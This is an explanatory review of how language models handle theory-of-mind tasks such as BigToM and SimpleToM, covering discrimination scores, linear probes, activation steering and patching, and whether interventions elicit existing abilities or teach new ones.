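# Theory-of-mind knowledge that language models hold but do not reliably express, and attempts to steer behaviour towards it

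## Theory of mind, its tests, and the tools for looking inside a model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability, and psychologists have since tested for it mostly in children. In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some also examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and found information about what a character in a story believes, which the model's answers often fail to reflect.

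Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found a case of this in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download. In one of their stories, a farmer named Ravi notices a branch full of ripe mangoes and goes to gather his tools. Meanwhile, a monkey eats the mangoes, and Ravi does not see it. The model had to choose whether Ravi believes the branch has ripe mangoes or no ripe mangoes. It chose "no ripe mangoes", which is the actual state of the branch but not what Ravi believes. Across stories of this kind, it chose correctly 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

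Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it processed such stories, each followed by a statement about the disputed fact. Each classifier had to predict whether the statement was true according to what the character believed. Most did no better than guessing, but the ten best were right on 70.5% to 79.5% of the stories in which the character is mistaken. These are averages over many stories, so they don't show whether the classifiers would be right about Ravi's, and judging one statement is a slightly different task from choosing between two answers. Still, the best classifiers beat the model's own answers by around forty percentage points. The model may hold the right answer in some form but fail to use it when it replies. Or the classifier may have learned from its labelled examples to compute something that the model never computes itself.

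### The false-belief task

A test of theory of mind needs someone with a false belief, because we can easily predict what a person with true beliefs will do by looking at the world. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for young children in 1983, using a story about a boy named Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a shorter story in a study of autistic children, and it became the standard one. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) gives a version in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will search when she returns, and the correct answer is the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble. Three-year-olds tend to point to the box, but most children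 answer correctly within the next two or three years.

A wrong answer is hard to interpret on its own. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how people reason about minds, separates two ways for a child to fail Wimmer and Perner's task. The child may have no representation of the other person's belief, or may have one with the wrong content. One could add a third, in which the child represents the belief correctly but still blurts out where the marble is. Knowing the true location can bias adults too, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom in which people who knew where an object was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there.

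Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as well as young children do. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that the models failed when the tasks were changed in small ways that would not alter a person's answer. The tests were part of the problem. There were few of them, psychologists had written them for people, and the Sally-Anne story has circulated so widely that models may have been trained on it.

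### BigToM and the story of Noor

To get around this, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built a set of new stories called BigToM, which many later experiments on the insides of models use. Every story follows one causal template, in which a character wants something, perceives the state of an object and forms a belief about it, and then an event changes the object. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, filled in the template 200 times, and the researchers assembled 25 versions of each result, for 5,000 test items in total.

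The best-known story is about Noor, a barista. A customer asks for a cappuccino with oat milk, and Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she attends to something else, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions, which differ only in whether Noor sees the swap. In the true-belief condition she sees it and correctly believes that the pitcher contains almond milk. In the false-belief condition she doesn't see it and still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.

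For their classifiers, Zhu and colleagues paired each ending with two statements and gave each statement two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to the main character, and the oracle label whether it is true according to an all-knowing reader.

| Ending | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
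| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

The labels agree in the first two rows and disagree in the last two. A classifier that detected only what is really in the pitcher would therefore get the protagonist label right in every true-belief story and wrong in every false-belief story, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

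BigToM asks about these stories in three ways. A forward-belief question goes from what the character perceived to what she believes, *P*(belief | percept): does Noor believe the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk? A forward-action question goes one step further and asks what she will do, for instance carry on with the pitcher or look for more oat milk. The story leaves her belief unstated, so to predict the action one has to pass through it:

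*P*(action | percept, desire) = Σ *P*(action | desire, belief) × *P*(belief | percept), summed over the beliefs she might hold.

In backward-belief questions, the reader has to infer what a character believes from her action, without being told whether she noticed the event. In another BigToM story, an octopus opens an oyster that Mei, a pearl diver, has spotted, and there is no pearl inside. Mei dives down to collect the oyster, so presumably she thinks it holds one. These questions are harder because the reader knows neither what Mei saw nor what she believes, and she may have seen the octopus and dived for another reason. People scored only 82% on these questions in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition.

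Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 both write their test and take it. They argue that writing the parts of a story in order is a different task from inferring a part that has been removed, and GPT-4 fell short of a perfect score on its own items. They also had Claude 2 write a set of items, and GPT-4 did about as well on those and outscored Claude 2. Some failures on altered stories have nothing to do with reasoning about belief. Several of the stories that tripped up earlier models involved a transparent container, and Gandhi and colleagues found that adding one line saying the character can see through it reduced GPT-4's errors. The model had misjudged what the character could see, but could work out what she would believe once it was told.

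### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A model that ignores Noor and always reports what is in the pitcher would score 100% in the true-belief condition and 0% in the false-belief condition. A model that missed the swap would get the reverse, so it would seem to understand false beliefs even though it had missed the event that makes the belief false. To guard against this, Gandhi and colleagues credited a false-belief answer only when the model also answered the true-belief version of the same story correctly.

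A single number that exposes both models is the discrimination score:

discrimination score = true-belief accuracy + false-belief accuracy − 1

Both score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that guesses also scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, while one that always answers correctly scores 1. If the model always picks one of two answers, the score equals how often it answers "oat milk" when Noor missed the swap minus how often it does so when she saw it. Zero means that the answers do not depend on what the character saw. Statisticians use the same formula, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests, and a test that declares everybody ill also scores 0.

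The discrimination score equals the share of stories that a model gets right in both versions, which is the stricter count that Gandhi and colleagues used, minus the share that it gets wrong in both. Mistral-7B answers 95% of forward-belief questions correctly in the true-belief condition and 33% in the false-belief condition, which gives a score of 0.28. It gets both versions right for 31% of stories, so it must get both wrong for about 3%. Nearly all its errors come from a tendency to answer according to the real state of the world.

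The table gives percentage accuracy in the true-belief and false-belief conditions, with the discrimination score in brackets. The accuracies come from Zhu and colleagues and are for stories that do not explicitly state the character's initial belief.

| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 99 / 98 (0.97) | 98 / 81 (0.79) | 86 / 53 (0.39) |
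| GPT-3.5 | 81 / 69 (0.50) | 97 / 19 (0.16) | 55 / 45 (0.00) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 95 / 33 (0.28) | 92 / 30 (0.22) | 91 / 22 (0.13) |

On true-belief accuracy alone, GPT-3.5 would pass for one of the best models at predicting actions.

A high discrimination score still does not prove that a model reasons about minds. In BigToM the two endings differ by a phrase such as "does not see", and a model could in principle learn to answer with the object's original state whenever the ending contains "not". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories in which two people paint a cup in different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. A model with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) named the right colour 87% of the time. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on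 whether the observer saw the first or the second painter, which suggests that it was partly repeating the latest colour. Three models with seven billion parameters solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

Multiple-choice scoring can also mark a model wrong when it identifies the right belief. Another BigToM character, Juan, does not notice that a cat has crushed his tomatoes. Mistral-7B picked the letter of the wrong option but correctly wrote next to it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. Some apparent failures to attribute a belief may therefore be failures to match a belief to a letter.

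### What happens inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Researchers need a model's parameters to examine it from the inside, but companies do not release them for models such as GPT-4o. Researchers therefore work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most of these are smaller.

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 of them. Every layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them:

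vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward part

Each layer adds to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so researchers call the vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

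The feed-forward addition works on each position separately, while attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. Llama-2-70B has 64 heads in each layer, 5,120 in all. In Noor's story, the word "almond" comes well before the end, so for the model to answer "almond milk", heads have to carry something about that word forward to the position where the answer begins. For the answer to depend on whether Noor saw the swap, heads have to carry that information forward too. A model that carried only the information about "almond" would answer "almond milk" even when Noor had not seen the swap, as Mistral-7B sometimes does.

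An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position, either in the residual stream or in a single head. The model computes new activations for every text, while its parameters stay fixed once training ends. With open weights, a researcher can record and overwrite activations while the model runs.

### Reading, steering and patching activations

The classifiers in Ravi's case were linear probes. To build one, a researcher feeds the model a few hundred stories with statements attached, records an activation **x** for each (usually at the final token, where everything relevant should have arrived) and notes the label, for example whether the protagonist would call the statement true. The probe is then the formula

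probability that the label is "true" = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*)

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in **x**, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets **w** and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels. The researcher then measures accuracy on stories that were not used in training. Activations can be pictured as points in a space. A linear probe succeeds if a flat boundary separates the "true" points from the "false" ones, and **w** is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

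A probe can show that information is present in the activations in a form that is easy to read off, but not that the model worked it out. The text already contains everything needed to infer Noor's belief, so a powerful enough classifier could derive it from any faithful copy of the text, even if the model had derived nothing. Researchers keep probes linear for this reason, although Zhu and colleagues found that a small neural network read beliefs more accurately than a linear probe. It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from the model and how much from the network. A second precaution is to scramble the labels and train the probe again. When Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, accuracy fell to chance. The accuracy they measured with the real labels was therefore not just a result of the probe having thousands of weights with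 which to fit any labels.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Activation steering can test this by adding a steering vector **v** to the model's activations while it runs, so that **x** becomes **x** + α**v**, where **v** sets the direction of the change and α its strength. Zhu and colleagues took their directions from the weights of their probes, while Bortoletto and colleagues subtracted the average activation on one kind of answer from the average on another. If the output changes in the expected way and a random vector of similar size has little effect, the direction has a causal influence on the answer.

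Steering can give some evidence that an ability was already there, provided researchers check both the false-belief and true-belief conditions. In the simplest set-up, **v** is the same for every story, so it carries no information about whether a particular character saw a particular event. A vector that just makes the model treat all characters as ignorant might raise false-belief accuracy from 30% to 60% while lowering true-belief accuracy from 90% to 60%. The false-belief result alone would look like an improvement, but the discrimination score is 0.20 both before and after steering. If the score rises, the answers have come to depend more on what the character saw. That information has to come from the model's own processing of the story, and steering has increased its effect on the answers. However, a strong push may send the model into states that it never enters by itself, where its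 behaviour is little guide to how it normally works.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run of the same model, rather than adding a vector that the researcher has constructed. Steele and colleagues describe a small example. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and, when asked what Anna thinks, answers "blue". In a second run, the colour is red. The researchers copy one small slice of the activation from the red run into the blue run, at the position where the model answers, and change nothing else. The model then answers "red". Copying a random slice does not change the answer. So the information that determines which colour the model names for Anna passes through that slice at that position.

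Researchers can trace where a piece of information travels by repeating the swap at other layers and positions, which they cannot do with a probe or a single steering vector. Patching can give misleading results when an algorithm searches for the slice that works best, as it did here, because the search may find a slice that flips answers but isn't part of the mechanism the model uses. Steele and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on further evidence, such as whether a slice found with one kind of story also works on another.

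### Earlier work on latent knowledge and truthfulness

The idea that a model's activations might hold better answers than its output came from research on truth, before anyone applied it to belief. In 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate text may repeat common mistakes even if it has some internal trace of what is correct. They looked for this trace without labelling statements as true or false. Since a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false, they searched the activations for a direction that respects this constraint over many such pairs. The direction they found separated true answers from false ones.

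In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues moved from reading a model's activations to steering them. They trained probes on labelled questions and answers to find the attention heads whose activations best distinguished truthful answers. According to Bortoletto and colleagues' summary, they then shifted those heads' activations along the truthful direction while the model was answering. In the title, they describe this as eliciting truthful answers. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, rather than training a new one into it.

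Zhu and colleagues used almost the same technique with different labels, which changes the problem more than it may seem. In Burns's and Li's work, a statement is either true or false, and a single direction can represent the difference. Studying belief also requires labelling whether a character believes the statement, and in the false-belief condition this label always conflicts with whether the statement is true. Steering a model towards the truth would make it more confident that the pitcher contains almond milk, but would not help anyone find out what Noor thinks.

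## Having an ability and expressing it

If steering makes a model answer correctly about Noor, the model may already have been able to work out her belief, or the steering vector may have added something the model lacked. Linguists and psychologists faced the same problem with people and animals long before language models existed.

In the 1960s Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

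If an obstacle hides an ability, removing the obstacle should reveal the ability. Without that condition, one could explain away any failure. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. This suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because they can't control their hands well. A chimpanzee's failure to speak English might also have a superficial cause, since it may have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the ability.

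Firestone argues that machines should be treated the same way. Some image classifiers give patterns of noise absurd-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such a list, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Other failures remain even when the test is fair. Nine image networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although there were only two possible answers and people find the task trivial.

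### Task demands in language models

A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. For instance, a child who knows where Sally will look may misunderstand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied this idea to language models.

Hu and Frank gave 13 open-weight models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in more and less demanding forms. In one comparison, the model either had to write the answer to a puzzle or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One puzzle asks for the price of a coat if a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The tempting answer is $3 and the right one is $1.50. In another comparison, they either asked the model in words which of two sentences was more grammatical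 or checked which sentence it gave the higher probability. The models generally did better on the less demanding forms, and the difference tended to be smaller in larger models. The Pythia models mostly didn't follow this trend, and it was not statistically significant for puzzles like the one about the coat.

Guessing may explain part of the difference on the puzzles, since a model without the ability will sometimes pick the right option by chance but will almost never produce it without being shown the options. Guessing can't explain the grammar result in the same way, because both versions of that test are a choice between two sentences. However, the trend with model size on the grammar test was only just significant (*p* = 0.046).

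Hu and Frank didn't test theory of mind, but the experiments on beliefs inside models mostly use models in the same size range. If the result carries over to theory of mind, tests are most likely to miss an ability in the smaller models. The least demanding format isn't always obvious. A fixed set of options helped the language models but made the image classifiers look less capable, and Mistral-7B stated Juan's belief correctly in words but picked the wrong letter.

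Changing the format can also make a model succeed without having the ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they spend much of the paper defining "tried" precisely for a machine. They think most researchers use a looser definition, under which a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. They object that such a model may succeed by coincidence. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Similarly, if a vector pushes a model towards "oat milk" whatever Noor saw, the model is right only by coincidence when "oat milk" is the correct answer.

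### Rival explanations of a gap

When a probe reads Noor's belief correctly and the model answers wrongly, there are at least five possible explanations.

The model may compute Noor's belief and hold it in the residual stream without using it to answer. In that case, the activations in the middle layers differ depending on whether she saw the swap, but the attention heads that the answer depends on retrieve the last milk mentioned, which is almond.

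A model may also use the belief for some questions only. It answers that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but then predicts that she will look for more oat milk, which would make sense only if she knew about the swap. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes a way to locate such failures. The method compares a model's success on a task when the model works unaided, when the prompt supplies the correct results of earlier steps, and when the prompt supplies wrong ones. For predicting Noor's action, the earlier step is working out her belief. If the model predicts her action correctly once the prompt states that she thinks the pitcher contains oat milk, it can infer an action from a belief. Its unaided failure must then come from not working out the belief or not applying it, and asking about the belief separately helps to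 tell which.

A general preference for one answer may also outweigh the model's representation of a character's belief. Suppose a model answers "oat milk" when an internal score is above zero and "almond milk" when it is below. The score gets +1 if Noor missed the swap and −1 if she saw it, and a preference for whatever is really in the pitcher adds −1.5 in both cases. The totals are −0.5 and −2.5, so the model answers "almond milk" both times and its discrimination score is 0. Adding 1.5 to each total gives +1 and −1, which makes both answers correct. Adding a constant can therefore raise the discrimination score from 0 to 1, but only because the internal score already depended on whether Noor saw the swap.

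With open weights, researchers can check whether the belief affects the output probabilities. In the example with the scores, "oat milk" is more probable when Noor missed the swap, even though the model never picks it. If her belief had no effect on the later layers, that probability would be about the same in both versions.

A probe may also succeed because of its own computation rather than the model's. If the activations merely record that Noor missed the swap and that the statement names oat milk, the probe might combine the two facts itself. The protagonist label is "true" if Noor saw the swap and the statement names almond milk, or if she missed it and the statement names oat milk. A linear probe that uses a weighted sum of "she saw it" and "it names oat milk" can get at most three of these four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, a linear probe that scores well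 above 75% overall shows that the activations already combine the two facts. This test doesn't work for a probe that only predicts whether Noor is mistaken, because that label depends on just one fact. Large networks also combine facts as a by-product, even when their parameters are random, so training the same probe on a random network provides a useful comparison.

Finally, the probe may track a cue that only correlates with belief, such as the word "not" in "does not see". The ending "The swap does not escape Noor" would expose this, because it contains "not" but Noor's belief is true.

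### What counts as a representation of someone's belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees. The criteria were designed for a model's own beliefs, meaning whether it internally marks a sentence as true. They need some adjustment to apply to a model's representation of someone else's belief.

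Accuracy requires decoded beliefs to be mostly right on questions we expect the model to know the answer to. A probe can meet this requirement without tracking truth, because it may track another property that coincides with truth in the test set. Azaria and Mitchell's probe classified statements about common facts as true or false with over 80% accuracy, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that this fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe for Noor's beliefs must match what she believes even when she is wrong, so it also has to be accurate on false-belief stories.

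Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. A model that is 90% confident in a sentence should be 10% confident in its negation. But Noor may have no opinion about the pitcher, in which case "Noor believes it contains oat milk" and "Noor believes it does not contain oat milk" are both false. The probabilities of these two sentences therefore need only add up to 1 or less, assuming she doesn't contradict herself. A method that forces them to add up to exactly 1, as is reasonable for a sentence and its negation, would attribute an opinion to her even when she has none.

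Uniformity requires that one way of decoding works across topics. Marks and Tegmark found that positive and negated statements about cities seem to have different truth directions, which is some evidence against uniformity even for truth. For other people's beliefs, the decoding also has to work across believers. A probe that decodes Noor's belief but not her coworker's may be picking up only the main character's point of view.

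To use a representation, the model must rely on it to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the representation. In the version where Noor sees the swap, they could change the model's representation of her belief from almond milk to oat milk. The model should then answer that she believes the pitcher contains oat milk and predict that she will carry on using it. It should still answer "almond milk" when asked what is really in the pitcher. If that answer changes too, the researchers have altered the model's representation of the pitcher's contents as well as of Noor's belief.

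If the model never used a representation, that representation would fail the use criterion, and there would be no belief-like state to express. The idea of unexpressed knowledge therefore makes sense only if the model uses the representation sometimes, or uses it too weakly to determine the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Harding's earlier requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. They consider it redundant for representations of truth, but it is useful here because it distinguishes the character's mistakes from the model's. Decoding "oat milk" is correct if Noor missed the swap, because that is what she still believes, but wrong if she saw it. If the model also answers "oat milk" when she saw the swap, that is some evidence that its answer depends on the representation.

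### Tests for telling elicitation from training

Six questions help to judge whether an intervention brought out an ability or added one. No single answer settles it.

1. Does the decoded belief beat the model's own answers? If not, there is no sign of anything hidden to bring out. The comparison should use the same stories and the question format in which the model does best, or the gap may only reflect a task demand.
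2. Does a probe on the raw input do as well? Such a probe might see only which words a story contains, or the vectors before the first layer. If it matches the probe on later activations, the model's processing has not made the belief any easier to read.
3. Did the researchers use correct answers to build the intervention, and how many? Answers used to choose the layer, the heads or the strength count too. If a thousand probes guess at random on 200 stories, the best of them will get about 61% right, so researchers have to measure the chosen one on fresh stories.
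4. Does the effect carry over to tasks that played no part in building the intervention? A vector built from belief questions that also improves predictions of actions has probably changed something on which both depend. The stories should be new as well, since a cue such as "does not see" would otherwise carry over with them.
5. Do random vectors of the same size fail? A disturbance that reduces a model to guessing may raise its false-belief accuracy from 30% to 50%, which looks like progress. A vector that represents something else, such as whether a statement is true, makes an even better comparison.
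6. Does the discrimination score rise, or does the model only come to prefer the other answer? If it rises, researchers can check whether they get the same rise by leaving the activations alone and changing how probable "oat milk" must be to count as the answer. In the example with the scores, moving the cut-off from 0 to −1.5 does exactly what adding 1.5 did. The information was then already in the output probabilities, and steering only corrected a bias.

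### Whether the distinction is empty

One could object that eliciting an ability is not really different from training one. Training always starts from something the model already has, so one could describe anything it learns as an ability that training brought out.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But adding the same vector to a layer's output every time is mathematically equivalent to adding a set of constants to that layer's parameters, a small change that training could also have made. So whether an ability appears through steering or training can't determine whether the model already had it.

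*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the model's probability of success to separate problems it has almost no chance of solving from those it solves reliably. This makes sense for problems that can't be solved by luck, but on a question with two options, a model can be right half the time by guessing.

A better reply is to measure how much information the training has to supply. Lessons can teach an English speaker Mandarin, but nobody would claim that they brought out Mandarin she already had, because the lessons have to supply the words. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a formula for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model:

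excess description length = total loss on *n* training examples, each measured before the model learns from it − *n* × average loss of the final model on unseen examples

The loss on an example, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is 1 bit when that probability is 50% and close to 0 when the model is almost certain of the correct answer. The first term adds up the losses on the examples when the model first sees them. Subtracting the loss that remains at the end gives the information that the model has learned and can apply to new cases.

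Suppose models A and B can only guess on two-option questions about beliefs before training, and both are nearly perfect after 1,000 examples. Model A reaches that accuracy after ten examples, so it absorbs about 10 bits. Model B improves steadily until the end, so its loss averages half a bit per example and it absorbs about 500 bits. The two models start with the same accuracy and end with the same accuracy, but B absorbed about fifty times as much information from the training examples. It is therefore more natural to describe A's training as elicitation and B's as teaching.

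This makes the distinction a matter of degree. The number of bits can also be misleading when a simple trick solves the task. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about the underlying rule, and that some early improvement may come only from learning the answer format. A model could learn to rely on the word "not" from very few examples, and the low number of bits would make it look as if it had understood Noor all along. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it on endings like "The swap does not escape Noor", where the trick gives the wrong answer.

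## Models that infer a belief but do not apply it

Some evidence that a model has an ability it does not use comes from its answers alone, without access to its activations. For example, a model may answer correctly about a character's belief but wrongly about her actions.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models infer a belief but fail to apply it. In one of its two-sentence stories, the chips in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answer three questions about her.

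1. Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see into the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will pay, and it is reasonable for her to. The first question asks directly what she knows, which Gu and colleagues call explicit theory of mind. The other two don't mention her knowledge, so the model has to infer that it matters. They call this applied theory of mind.

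The stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people lack information, such as hidden flaws in second-hand goods and the contents of a locked phone. Unlike BigToM's stories, they contain no phrases such as "does not see", so a model has to infer from everyday knowledge what Mary could have noticed. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators accepted. They then tested 21 models. Every question has two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of the models.

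| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Many of the scores in the last column are far below 50%, so these models weren't guessing. Llama-3.1-405B labelled reasonable behaviour unreasonable nine times out of ten, as if the characters knew what the reader knows. Some much smaller models scored higher on this question, close to 50%, probably because they were guessing.

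The word "reasonable" could be part of the problem, because buying mouldy chips is reasonable given what Mary knows but not given the facts. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and accuracy never rose above 30%. People who answered questions about 50 of the stories did about as well on the third question as on the others, so they evidently understood the word as intended. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is the cleaner comparison.

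### Reminders and step-by-step reasoning

Gu and colleagues also tested whether hints would close the gap. One hint, a reminder, put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before asking one of the other questions. Another, a chain-of-thought prompt, told the model to think step by step before answering, and a more specific version also told it to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy on what the character will do, and the second is accuracy on whether that behaviour was reasonable.

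| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5 / 15.3 | 58.2 / 10.0 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| Think step by step | 62.8 / 39.2 | 57.2 / 35.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 25.8 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Think about who is aware of what | 87.4 / 86.7 | 87.5 / 79.9 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and awareness prompt | 93.5 / 94.7 | 94.9 / 90.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

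Another story shows how general reasoning can fail to help. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or keep away and call animal control. It reasoned at some length about the danger of touching the toolbox and chose animal control, but its reasoning didn't address how the neighbour could know about the snake. When the prompt mentioned awareness, its reasoning included the fact that the neighbour didn't know.

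The reminder contains only the model's own answer, so the large gains suggest that these models can often infer an action from a belief once the prompt states the belief. Much of the gain may come simply from drawing attention to awareness, since the awareness prompt helped about as much or more in most cases without supplying an answer. But the scores don't show whether a model without a hint fails to work out that Mary is ignorant, or works it out and fails to apply it.

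SimpleToM also lacks a true-belief condition. The character never knows the key fact, so a model that assumed nobody knows anything would get all three questions right. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested, scored 91.8% on awareness but 22.1% on behaviour, while a version three times its size scored 62.1% on awareness. A habit of answering "no" would explain the small model's 91.8% better than skill. The hints may also have worked partly by making models assume ignorance.

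Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a model can answer them from the real state of the world. But without these stories, there is no discrimination score.

### Belief and action questions in BigToM

BigToM has both conditions, and its early results show the same gap. In the scores that Zhu and colleagues list, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered 82% of belief questions correctly in the false-belief condition but only 27% of action questions. Its discrimination score was 0.64 for beliefs and 0.23 for actions. The first version of Claude dropped from 82% on belief questions to 28% on action questions in the false-belief condition, and its discrimination score dropped from 0.79 to 0.26. GPT-4 had a smaller drop, from 98% to 81%.

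In the true-belief condition, text-davinci-003 got 96% of actions right but only 82% of beliefs. If it had predicted Noor's actions from the beliefs it attributed to her, its mistakes about beliefs should usually have led to mistakes about actions. It seems instead to have predicted actions mainly from what was really in the pitcher.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested GPT-4 on a task in which a listener has to work out what an utterance means when a false belief is involved, and then choose an action. GPT-4 frequently chose actions without properly taking the belief into account.

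### Familiar stories and the word "thinks"

Correct answers about beliefs have so far counted as evidence of an ability, but models may produce them by recognising a familiar kind of story. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took stories that GPT-3.5 had solved and changed them so that the character should no longer be fooled. In one of the original stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving the word a 99% probability.

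Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the probability of "chocolate" was still 95%. It was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend had told her that the bag held popcorn and she believed him. Even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, it was 87%.

Ullman argues that a few failures should count for more than many successes, and compares the model to a machine that someone claims can multiply. If the machine gets a hundred small problems like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

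Some of the failures may come from gaps in the model's knowledge of the physical world. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes later work that removed many of the errors by spelling out what details such as transparency imply. Gandhi and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4. Gaps in physical knowledge would explain the failure with the transparent bag better than the failure with the label that Sam wrote herself.

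Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a passage about the transparent bag that didn't mention belief. The passage said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag, and the model had to fill in what Sam loves eating. It preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. The model was therefore right on the indirect question and wrong on the belief question, the reverse of the SimpleToM result. But the bag did contain popcorn, so the two tests share a pattern: answers to the indirect question were closer to the facts, while answers to the belief question attributed a mistake or ignorance to the character.

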